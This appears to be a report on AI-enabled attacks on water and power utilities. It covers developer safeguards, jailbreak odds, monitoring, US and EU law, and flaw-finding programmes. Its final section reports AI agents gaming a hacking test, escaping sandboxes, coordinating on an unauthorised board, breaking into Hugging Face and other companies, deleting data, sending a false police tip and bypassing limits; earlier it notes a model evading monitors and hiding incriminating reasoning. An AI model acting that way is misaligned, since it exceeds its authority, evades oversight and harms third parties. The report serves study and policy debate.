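The simplest safeguard is to train the model to refuse. But a model that refuses at first may comply when pressed, as Claude did in Monterrey. Users also look for jailbreaks, which are unusual prompts that get around a model's safeguards. In OpenAI's tests with cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

That is a large improvement, but an attacker can keep trying. If a model fails to refuse a share *q* of such requests, and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

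P = 1 − (1 − q)<sup>n</sup>

The chance passes 50% on the eighth attempt with Astra's *q* of 0.085, and on the second with the older model's 0.41. The formula is only a rough guide, because real attempts are not independent and repeated failures may draw attention to an account. But it shows why developers don't rely on refusals alone.

They add classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Anthropic published an unusually detailed list of what the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, an earlier version of its current model, should block. It sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories:

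- Prohibited uses include malware development and "cyber-physical sabotage", which means manipulating physical processes such as power, water, transport or medical devices by digital means.
- High-risk dual uses are normal work for security professionals but closely resemble attacks. They include breaking into systems to test them and assessing the security of industrial controllers.
- Low-risk dual uses include scanning public systems and finding flaws that other tools can already find. The classifiers allow many of these requests but still block a large share.
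- Benign uses include installing security updates, setting up firewalls, analysing logs and responding to incidents.

Anthropic therefore has no cyber threshold in its main safety policy, but its rules for blocking requests explicitly name power and water. These rules can also hinder utilities, because Anthropic meant the classifiers to block the second category as well until it had better ways to limit access to people it trusted. An engineer who wanted Fable 5 to test a water plant's controllers could be refused, just as a hacker could, but could still ask for help with updates and logs.

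Anthropic deliberately set a wide "safety margin", so that a request had to look clearly safe to get through, and accepted that this would block more harmless ones. OpenAI warned that Astra's checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate defensive work. A wide margin seems reasonable for an attack that could poison a town. But it also hinders the people who protect the town, and a small utility has few other experts to ask.

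Anthropic also drafted a scale for how dangerous a jailbreak is. It scores how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. If the first score is zero, the jailbreak gets the lowest rating regardless of the others. For example, a jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software, would have rated as serious in December 2021. Today it would rate zero because every scanner detects the flaw.

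This is a sensible way to decide which jailbreaks to fix first. It fits operational technology (OT) less well, because a controller can stay in service for 15 years without an update. A flaw that gives an attacker nothing new against an office network may still let them into a water plant's systems.

### Restricted access

A developer can avoid some of these conflicts by giving different users different versions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) announced one underlying model in two forms. Fable 5.2 has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and anyone can use it. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2. OpenAI opened Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities first to a small group of testers and then to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

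Anthropic's 2024 plan for its safeguards set out two criteria for deciding who qualifies, which are how trustworthy the applicant is and how beneficial the intended use would be. A security company with a long record can probably meet both. A rural water district may have a more urgent need but no specialist who could apply, let alone use the model well.

Restricting access also creates new targets. An attacker might steal an approved user's login or take a job at an approved company. Theft of the model itself would be worse, so restricted access depends on AI security, in the sense of protecting AI systems.

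### Watching for misuse

Some misuse gets past every barrier, so developers look for it afterwards. Anthropic's 2024 plan described how a small, cheap model could scan conversations and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one. People would review difficult cases, and the company would retrain its classifiers to recognise any new jailbreaks it found.

OpenAI extended its monitoring to what Astra does on its own. Classifiers check the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task automatically. According to Constantin, the new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes safeguards of this kind from research through to public release. These safeguards can fail. OpenAI found Astra less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and it could sometimes evade monitors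 when testers told it to.

Monitoring is more useful against a long campaign than against a single question. An attacker who spends weeks exploring a utility's network leaves evidence in the developer's records, while a request for a short script may look like ordinary engineering. An attacker can also divide the work between developers' models. The Monterrey attacker used models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, so neither company could see the whole attack in its own records.

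### When the weights are public

Almost all of these controls depend on the developer running the model. Once the developer publishes the model's parameters, or weights, anyone can run a copy on their own computers. The copy comes without the developer's classifiers and monitors, and the developer has no account to close. The model keeps its refusal training, but a user can undo much of it with further training that costs far less than building the model. If the developer later discovers a danger, it cannot recall the copies.

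A developer can instead try to keep the model from learning to attack. The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing cyberattack material from the training data, The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, still well above its predecessor's 33%.

Removing the material therefore undid only about a sixth of the gain over the predecessor. Much of the skill probably came from general ability in programming and problem-solving, which a developer can't remove without making the model less useful for everything else. Even so, removing material is one of the few measures that still works after release, because there is no safeguard to switch off. Someone could restore the missing knowledge by training the model on attack material, but that takes data, money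 and some expertise. Moonshot published the weights on November 4, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

Companies that host open-weight models for paying customers could add some protection by screening requests, much as developers do. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI proposes that governments require hosts, as well as developers and users, to secure the systems they control. Screening by hosts wouldn't stop a state hacking group that runs a model on its own computers, the kind of attacker American agencies have blamed for the most serious attacks on water systems.

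The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, so restricting a closed model mostly delays attackers' access to its abilities. The delay is valuable if defenders use it.

### California's two bills

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, dealt directly with attacks on infrastructure. It covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations at a cost of over $100 million, and it would have forbidden developers to release one that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". One kind of critical harm was mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack or series of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill counted both attacks by a model and attacks for which a model provided "precise instructions", so it covered autonomous agents as well as hackers using an AI assistant.

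Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them in high-risk settings, and could give the public a false sense of security. He argued that smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. This argument has some merit for water systems, since a fairly weak model may be enough to attack a controller with no password.

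A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026. It is mainly about transparency and does not forbid the release of a dangerous model. Developers of models above the same 10<sup>26</sup> threshold have to publish certain information about them, and those with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. As Anthropic noted when it endorsed the bill, developers have to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. They face fines if they break their commitments.

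The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or certain other conduct with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

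The cyberattack clause therefore covers an AI agent that attacks a power grid by itself, but not hackers who direct a model step by step to do the same damage. For weapons, the law covers even a model that only advises a person on building one. SB 1047 had no such gap for cyberattacks, and SB 53 does not mention critical infrastructure in its definition.

Cases in between are harder to classify. If a hacker tells an agent to disable a utility and then leaves it to work, a person has chosen the target but nobody has supervised the attack. The statute doesn't define "meaningful", so a court could reasonably decide either way. As agents need less direction, the clause may cover more human-initiated attacks. It probably wouldn't cover the attack in Monterrey, even if that attack had caused a disaster, because a person guided the model throughout.

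The definition also excludes information that a model provides if a similar version is publicly available from a source other than an AI model. The August scripts drew on public information about controllers and their flaws. The definition further requires the harm to come from a single incident, so moderate damage at a hundred utilities might not qualify, depending on whether a court treated the campaign as one incident.

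### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now resembles California's law more closely. The version the legislature passed in 2025 set the threshold for harm at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and its clause on AI conduct covered only models acting with "no meaningful human intervention". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. The amended act largely adopts California's definitions, including the one for cyberattacks, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

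The EU AI Act covers more, through two sets of rules. The first applies to general-purpose models powerful enough to pose what the act calls systemic risks. Their developers must test them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. They also apply to open-weight models, which the act exempts only from some lighter duties.

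A voluntary Code of Practice shows developers how to comply. One of the four systemic risks that signatories must always consider is cyber offence, meaning risks from enabling "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks, including on critical systems". The code cites critical infrastructure as an example of a critical system and refers to lowering barriers for "malicious actors". Unlike California's definition, it clearly covers attacks that people direct. Loss of control is one of the other three risks.

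OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy both California and the EU. Its description of cyber offence follows the EU's almost word for word but omits the example of critical infrastructure. A developer that keeps one framework for both places may therefore assess human-directed attacks everywhere, although California law does not require this. Each company chooses whether to do so, and one that does no business in Europe would have less reason to.

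The EU act also defines serious incidents, which include any "serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure" that an AI system directly or indirectly leads to. Signatories to the code must report such a disruption within two days of learning that their model was involved. Most of the attacks of July 2026 would not count as irreversible, because the utilities switched to manual operation and recovered. A developer might also never learn that someone had used its model in an attack.

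The act's other relevant rules cover high-risk AI systems, including AI that operators use as a safety component in managing road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A system that monitors water pressure to prevent an accident could qualify, but a tool used only for cybersecurity does not. The rules require human oversight, accuracy and protection against tampering. They were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2, 2027. Because they cover the AI a utility installs, they don't protect a plant without such AI from an attacker who uses a chatbot.

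The table compares the laws. "AI failures" means malfunctions with no attacker, such as an AI controller that mismanages a grid.

| Law | Human-directed attacks | Autonomous attacks | AI failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Yes, if the model gives precise instructions or carries out the attack | Yes | Only if the harm is comparably grave |
| California SB 53 (in force) | No, unless the person exercises no meaningful oversight | Yes | Mainly if the model evades control |
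| New York RAISE Act, as amended (from January 2027) | As in California | Yes | As in California |
| EU rules for general-purpose models, with the Code of Practice (in force) | Yes, as cyber offence | Yes, as cyber offence or loss of control | Partly, through loss of control and incident reports |
| EU rules for high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Only attacks on the operator's own AI | Only attacks on the operator's own AI | Yes, in safety components |

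A "yes" in the table means that developers must consider the risk of attacks whose harm would exceed the law's threshold. It doesn't mean that they must prevent every such attack or pay for the damage.

Cyberattacks seem to have become more prominent in Anthropic's proposals for federal law. In December 2025 the company called for developers to publish how they manage serious risks, giving weapons and misaligned AI as examples. In June 2026 it proposed that developers answer to a government agency with power to act on test results, and it named offensive cyber operations as one of four categories of risk. The new wording is not limited to models acting alone.

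### What a water utility gets from these controls

A utility benefits from an AI developer's safeguards and access limits without doing anything itself. In the earlier example, AI doubled the number of capable groups and raised break-ins from 50 to 100. If those measures kept half of the new groups from getting useful help, there would be 75 break-ins. If those groups then found an open-weight model that helped them as much, the number would return to 100. Taking controllers offline halved the break-ins in that example and would do so whichever model the attackers used.

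These controls probably help most against the kind of attacker Dragos worried about after Monterrey, a criminal with no knowledge of industrial systems who comes across a water plant by accident. That attacker is likely to use a popular model and may give up when it refuses. A state group can run its own copy of an open-weight model, write the script without AI, or split the job into requests that look harmless.

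The utility has little influence over any of this. It usually has no contract with the developer of the model an attacker uses, and it can't choose that company's thresholds. Under SB 53, incident reports go to the state, and developers don't have to warn the utility. A developer that notices someone studying a particular plant could still call its operators, which might give them time to disconnect a controller.

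A developer cannot replace a utility's default password or restore the water supply after an attack. Restrictions on its models may keep a new ability from most attackers for some months, until open-weight models catch up. In that time a utility can change a password or take a controller off the internet, but replacing a plant's old controllers usually takes much longer.

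## How flaws in infrastructure are found and fixed

AI developers also offer their models to defenders, who use them to find flaws in software before attackers do. This has made finding flaws much faster, but repairs have not kept up. Flaws in operational technology (OT) are especially hard to repair because an update often has to wait for a planned shutdown.

### One flaw, from discovery to repair

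By May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had withheld from the public, had found a serious flaw in wolfSSL. Billions of devices use wolfSSL, a library of cryptographic code that manufacturers build into their products. The flaw would have let an attacker forge the digital certificates that prove a website's identity, and so run a convincing copy of a bank's site.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May 22, describes what happens after such a discovery. One of six outside security firms, or occasionally Anthropic, reproduces the problem and judges how serious it is. The reviewers then check whether a fix already exists and write a report for the maintainers, the people who look after the code. These checks are necessary because the model makes mistakes. Of 1,752 flaws it had rated high or critical in severity, reviewers confirmed 90.6% as real but only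 62.4% as that serious.

The maintainers write a patch, a change to the code that removes the flaw. This takes two weeks on average for the serious flaws that Mythos Preview finds. By convention, researchers wait to publish a flaw until 90 days after discovering it or about 45 days after a patch becomes available, whichever comes first, so that users have time to install the patch.

wolfSSL now has its patch, but that alone does not protect a water plant. Suppose that one of the plant's controllers uses the library. The controller's manufacturer has to put the corrected code into its own software, check that the controller still works, and release an update. The utility has to find out that its controller is affected, test the update, and install it when the equipment can safely stop.

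If the manufacturer no longer supports the controller, the utility can instead take it off the internet and let only a few approved computers connect to it. The flaw is still there, but far fewer people can reach it.

AI has shortened the first step, finding flaws, the most. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models' scores on CyberGym, an academic test of finding flaws, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. Models can also draft reports and patches. They can do much less to shorten the wait for a shutdown, which depends on when a town can do without its pumps.

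### Where the queue forms

Anthropic publishes figures for the flaws its models find in open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. The table compares the figures for May and November. The May figures come from eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags*. The November figures in the first two rows come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026), and the other November figures come from Anthropic's disclosure page (Anthropic, 2026).

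| Stage | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed by reviewers | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |

Some flaws are waiting for review and others for repair. The review queue is longer. In November, more than 30,000 possible flaws were still waiting for a person to check them. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 150 flaws a week and learned of about 23 patches a week. The share of reported flaws with a known patch doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the number without a known patch tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

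Some of those 4,460 are probably not real flaws, because Anthropic sends unreviewed reports to maintainers who ask for them. Others may have patches that nobody announced. In May Anthropic gave unannounced patches as one reason for the low number of patches, and said most reports were still within the 90-day period. It also acknowledged that maintainers were overloaded and that some had asked it to slow down. By November the reports from May were long past 90 days, so overload probably explains more of the delay than it did in May.

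Organisations that repair their own code have moved much faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Anthropic's business customers used a weaker public model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. These organisations didn't have to wait for volunteers or verify outside reports. A water utility, by contrast, didn't write the software in its controllers and usually can't change it.

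Critics read the same figures more harshly. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, published in June, the security specialist Schneier (2026) wrote that almost none of the dangerous flaws had patches, and objected that Anthropic asked people to trust it without releasing details. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, counted only 217 fixes among the 37,966 findings. That count comes from a separate public ledger and is about a third of Anthropic's own. Measuring fixes against all 37,966 findings is also somewhat unfair to maintainers, who had never received reports of most of them.

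According to VulnCheck, Anthropic had marked 1,654 findings as duplicates and withdrawn another 419, and the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's automated scanning service. Anthropic reports that 94.2% of reviewed findings are real. Its *About this dashboard* explains that this share includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers decided not to fix, so a correct report can still waste a volunteer's time.

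### Project Glasswing

These findings come from a programme that Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026. According to the launch text, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to a group that included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also promised up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Within weeks, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software.

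OT suppliers were largely missing from the first group. Nextgov/FCW's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* reported in May that the suppliers and their industry groups had been pressing for access. One person familiar with the discussions said the people who chose the first members "weren't thinking in those terms". The complaint was reasonable, since Iran-backed hackers had recently disrupted American infrastructure through controllers made by Rockwell Automation, an OT supplier. But starting with operating systems and browsers made some sense, because utilities use them too and attackers often enter through the office network.

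On June 2, Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledges that the first group underrepresented power, water, healthcare and communications. For most of the partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. That criterion favours large suppliers, whose patches can protect thousands of plants at once, but it does little directly for a district that serves 5,000 people using equipment its supplier no longer updates.

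Dragos, the OT security company that analysed the Monterrey intrusion, also joined Project Glasswing and used Mythos Preview to look for flaws in its own products. In *Dragos Joins Anthropic’s Project Glasswing to Strengthen Security Across Critical Infrastructure*, its technology chief, Lavender, notes that most AI tools for finding flaws were developed on office software. Dragos hopes to learn from the project how well they work on the programs that run a power grid.

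### Gold Eagle

If several companies scan the same software with similar models, maintainers may receive many reports of the same flaw. On July 14, 2026, the US government launched Gold Eagle, a vulnerability clearinghouse, partly to prevent this, after an executive order in June called for one. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that the Treasury Department houses it, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA.

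Gold Eagle's tasks cover most of the steps from finding a flaw to repairing it. Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*, a law firm's summary, lists coordinating the search for flaws, confirming them, deciding which to repair first and distributing the patches. AI developers take part alongside providers of essential services. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) quotes the national cyber director as saying that these include developers of open-source models, but does not say which ones.

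White House officials said at the launch of the Gold Eagle clearinghouse that it had already begun to receive and prioritise flaws, but they did not say how many had been repaired (White House, 2026). In *Gold Eagle Initiative*, the law firm McDonald Hopkins said it was unclear how the system would work. The water sector's information-sharing centre told its members about the clearinghouse two days after the launch. A notice can help a utility decide which flaw to repair first, but someone at the utility still has to make the repair.

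Michael Coe of the American Public Power Association, which represents community-owned electric utilities, told S&P Global (2026) that patches would have to come as quickly as AI could find flaws. With money from the Energy Department, his association runs a programme that assesses the security of members' office systems and operational technology (OT). These assessments can find weak passwords or exposed controllers, which a scan of a manufacturer's code would not reveal.

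### The "limited window" and the Cyber Mission

On August 27, 2026, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other organisations published an open letter warning that only a "limited window" remained to strengthen defences against AI-enabled attacks (CBS News, *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*, 2026). The letter had more than 100 signatories and called on governments and technology companies to act (Sabin, *Tech giants warn time is running out to prepare for AI threats*, 2026).

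The window is the period when defenders have stronger models than most attackers. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within six to 12 months, and warned that those companies might release them without adequate safeguards. Some of the signatories sell both the models and the tools for defending against them, so they gain if customers feel rushed. But the warning fits the evidence that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months.

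OpenAI has its own programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives approved defenders access to its models for security work. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure* that both companies give businesses and governments this access for free. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids* that OpenAI has also backed its effort with $1 billion.

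Anthropic turned more directly to OT on October 8, when it launched the Cyber Mission. In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) said Glasswing's partners had found many flaws but conceded that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". The mission's Critical Infrastructure Defense Program provides models, engineers and research on attackers to companies that already protect utilities. The 11 founding partners include Dragos, Hitachi, Nozomi Networks and Rockwell Automation, so this time OT suppliers were involved from the start.

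Working through these companies is probably wiser than offering a model to each utility, because the companies' engineers know the equipment and operators already give them access to it. However, *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure* (Sabin, 2026) reports that it is unclear how the companies would test and install fixes without disrupting service. Anthropic started with a small group of partners to learn what works.

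The Cyber Mission also includes OSS Scanner, a free service that regularly checks open-source projects whose maintainers sign up. Its reports go out without human review, and Constantin notes that Anthropic limits its liability to $1,000. Skipping the review means reports don't wait in a queue at the security firms, but maintainers have to check them instead. That may suit a large project with paid staff, but it may only add to the backlog of a volunteer who was already behind.

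### What AI cannot fix

When Anthropic launched the Cyber Mission, it wrote that "critical infrastructure is hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix." Repairing every flaw in a controller's code would not stop someone who can log in with a default password. Taking the controller off the internet would help, but the utility's technician would then need another way to work on the pumps from home.

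Old equipment is harder to fix, and Constantin points out that its known flaws can go unfixed for years. If a model found a hundred more flaws in a controller whose manufacturer has stopped issuing updates, the utility would have no patches to install. It would have a better argument for replacing the controller, and perhaps a reason to isolate it sooner.

Staff and money are scarce too. In June, Anthropic offered up to $15 million in Claude credits to state, local, tribal and territorial governments, with up to $100,000 for each of the smaller ones. StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program* reports that large districts running power and water systems might also qualify. Claude could help an engineer read logs or plan an upgrade, but the credits can't pay for a new controller or for an engineer to install it.

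A utility with staff to fix flaws must decide which to fix first. Researchers and companies disclosed about 100,000 software flaws in 2026, of which attackers were known to have used 1,363, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026), a Reuters report. AI could help by comparing a utility's list of equipment with the flaws attackers are using, though many small utilities would first have to make that list.

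Publishing a patch can make an unpatched plant less safe, because attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. Google reported in November that attackers were using language models to do this, according to the Associated Press report *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026). An office can often install the patch before attackers find the flaw, but a treatment plant that has to wait for its next shutdown may not be able to.

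Anthropic plans to reduce its disclosure period for serious flaws to 30 days in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). A shorter period puts pressure on slow vendors and gives office users earlier warning. It also makes isolating operational technology (OT) more important, because many operators could not finish testing an update in a month.

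### The cost of haste

Installing patches quickly is also risky. Between November 11 and 17, 2026, outages hit Microsoft's email and workplace tools, JPMorgan Chase's payments, some Apple services and a classified network at the National Security Agency. A fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours. Grantham-Philips and her colleagues linked these failures to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. Microsoft alone fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier.

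The evidence for that connection is strong in only one of these cases. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some NSA systems did "not come back up" after staff patched them. The patches followed an October alert about serious flaws that AI had helped find in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a hidden defect in a network fix from the summer. It said AI had not caused the outage, but didn't say what the fix was for. JPMorgan blamed a software bug. The government and the companies found no sign that the outages were connected or that an attack had caused them.

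A mistake in an emergency patch to a core system could plausibly spread widely, because everything else depends on the components being changed. Yuval Itzchakov, who runs technology at a security company, told Reuters that these patches are now installed within hours, often without full testing.

An operator has to weigh this danger against the danger of an attack. Let *a* be the chance that an attacker uses the flaw before the next planned shutdown, and *A* the harm that would follow. Let *f* be the added chance that a rushed update fails, and *F* the harm from that failure. Rushing is worthwhile only if

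a × A > f × F

Suppose an attack or a faulty update would each stop the plant for a day, so that *A* and *F* are equal. About 1.4% of the flaws disclosed in 2026 are known to have been used against anyone. If a rushed update had a 2% chance of stopping the plant, it would be more dangerous than leaving an average flaw unpatched. This changes if attackers are already using the flaw against similar controllers, or if they could use it to disable an alarm and injure someone. Isolating the controller reduces *a* without installing anything untested, so it is often the best first response in OT, even when a patch exists.

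The November outages mostly affected office systems and ordinary software, and engineers restored them fairly quickly. A failed update in a water plant could have physical effects, so patching within hours, which may suit a browser, would be a poor practice for industrial control systems.

### AI safety work or ordinary cybersecurity

Anthropic's reasons for Glasswing support calling it AI safety work. The company had built a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Britain's AI Security Institute found it was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks. Anthropic said no developer had safeguards strong enough to release such a model safely, so it kept the model from the public and gave defenders a head start. On this view, repairing software reduces a risk that Anthropic's research had raised. The work fits Harding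 and Kirk-Giannini's definition of AI safety because it is meant to reduce harm from AI.

One argument for treating the protection of infrastructure from AI-enabled attack as ordinary cybersecurity is that the flaws can be exploited without AI. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that a human attacker could have used at any time. The rules for reporting flaws also long predate language models. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had already run a two-year competition in which teams built AI systems to find and patch flaws in software that infrastructure uses. Lavender describes Glasswing as bringing "a new tool to that established practice, not a substitute for it".

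Anthropic also stands to profit from Glasswing. Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move". ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* described it as a commercial advantage that competitors would struggle to match, and noted that the expansion came as Anthropic prepared to go public. In the launch text, Anthropic set a price for using Mythos Preview after the free credits ran out. It has since released a paid product that scans customers' code.

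A company could want both safer software and new customers, and a commercial motive does not make a repair less effective. Its spending is better evidence of its priorities. Anthropic's first commitment was up to $100 million in credits for its own model and $4 million in donations, so at most $1 in 25 went to the people who maintain open-source software. That was a natural choice for a company with a new model and spare credits. The commitment also paid mostly for finding flaws, but the shortage turned out to be in repairing them. In June the company said it would gradually shift its support toward repair. VulnCheck's November count showed nearly 12,000 new findings since September and only 15 new fixes in the ledger, which suggests that the shift had not yet had much effect.

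An engineer at a water plant does the same work whether or not protecting infrastructure counts as part of AI safety, but the answer affects who should pay for it. If programmes to find and fix flaws exist to reduce a danger that AI developers helped create, the developers have a reason to fund the slow and unprofitable parts, such as reviewing reports, supporting volunteers and helping small utilities isolate old controllers. If the programmes are a security service like any other, utilities and their contractors would expect to pay for what they use. When Anthropic launched its infrastructure programme in October, it did not say whether partners would get its models free or who would cover the computing costs.

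## When an AI system attacks without being told to

A person chose the victim in every real attack described so far, even in Monterrey, where the model picked out the link to the water utility's industrial systems. In 2026 several AI companies disclosed break-ins in which no person had chosen the victim. The two best-documented sets of cases come from OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither set includes an attack on power or water, but these cases are the hardest to assign to safety or security, because each was a breach for the company that was broken into and a malfunction for the AI company.

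### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, announced on July 16, 2026, that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its production network. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no sign of tampering with the public models on its platform. Hugging Face detected the intrusion largely with its own AI. On July 20, OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents.

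The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an AI agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden text as proof. OpenAI wanted to measure what its models could do, so it ran them with weaker safeguards than its public products have. It intended most of the agents to work alone and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they got around those controls and into outside companies' systems. Many of them had tasks they could not solve. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks before July, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

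OpenAI let two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research examine the agents' messages and written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release. In a summary of the same title, the Redwood investigator estimated that the public model GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity (Greenblatt, 2026).

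The agents seem to have attacked a real company mainly to learn how the test was scored. They had found a way to cheat that produced the right answers, but they expected the scoring program to reject answers obtained that way. OpenAI's scoring program did not check how answers were obtained, so the information could not have improved their scores.

Some agents recognised that the attack went beyond their task. One wrote that it was "arguably unauthorized" but still looked for reasons to continue. Greenblatt reports that the agents worked hard to hide their cheating from the scoring program but rarely seemed to want to deceive people.

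These findings are limited because METR looked at one week in July, did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, and had to use unreliable AI agents to read much of the material. The motive is also inferred from what the attacking agents wrote, which may not match what caused their behaviour.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". In late May, one of its teams had noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant the behavior was. OpenAI rebuilt the affected service and resumed the tests, and the agents found new ways out within days.

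### Anthropic's incidents

The incidents Anthropic reported in the summer were more serious than those it reported in October. In September, it published an assessment of four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to the fictional target's, copied its users' data and deleted records. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed.

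Anthropic first described these cases as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated. It later concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased toward finishing the task. When its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points within the incident with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An unreleased research model stopped once it identified its target as real, but it usually continued when researchers reran it, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

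The October cases were milder. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude using a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, reaching data its owner had restricted, and bypassing limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

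One case began on July 18, when Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, and that the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October. Anthropic attributes most of the October cases to what it calls persistence, meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it should stop. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

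### What the incidents show about infrastructure

The break-ins at Hugging Face and at the companies in Anthropic's tests show that an AI agent can get into a professionally run company's systems when nobody has chosen that company as a target. Many small utilities are easier to break into, but the incidents do not show that an agent would try, or that it could damage a pump once inside. The evidence that AI can move industrial equipment comes from laboratory tests in which people set the goal.

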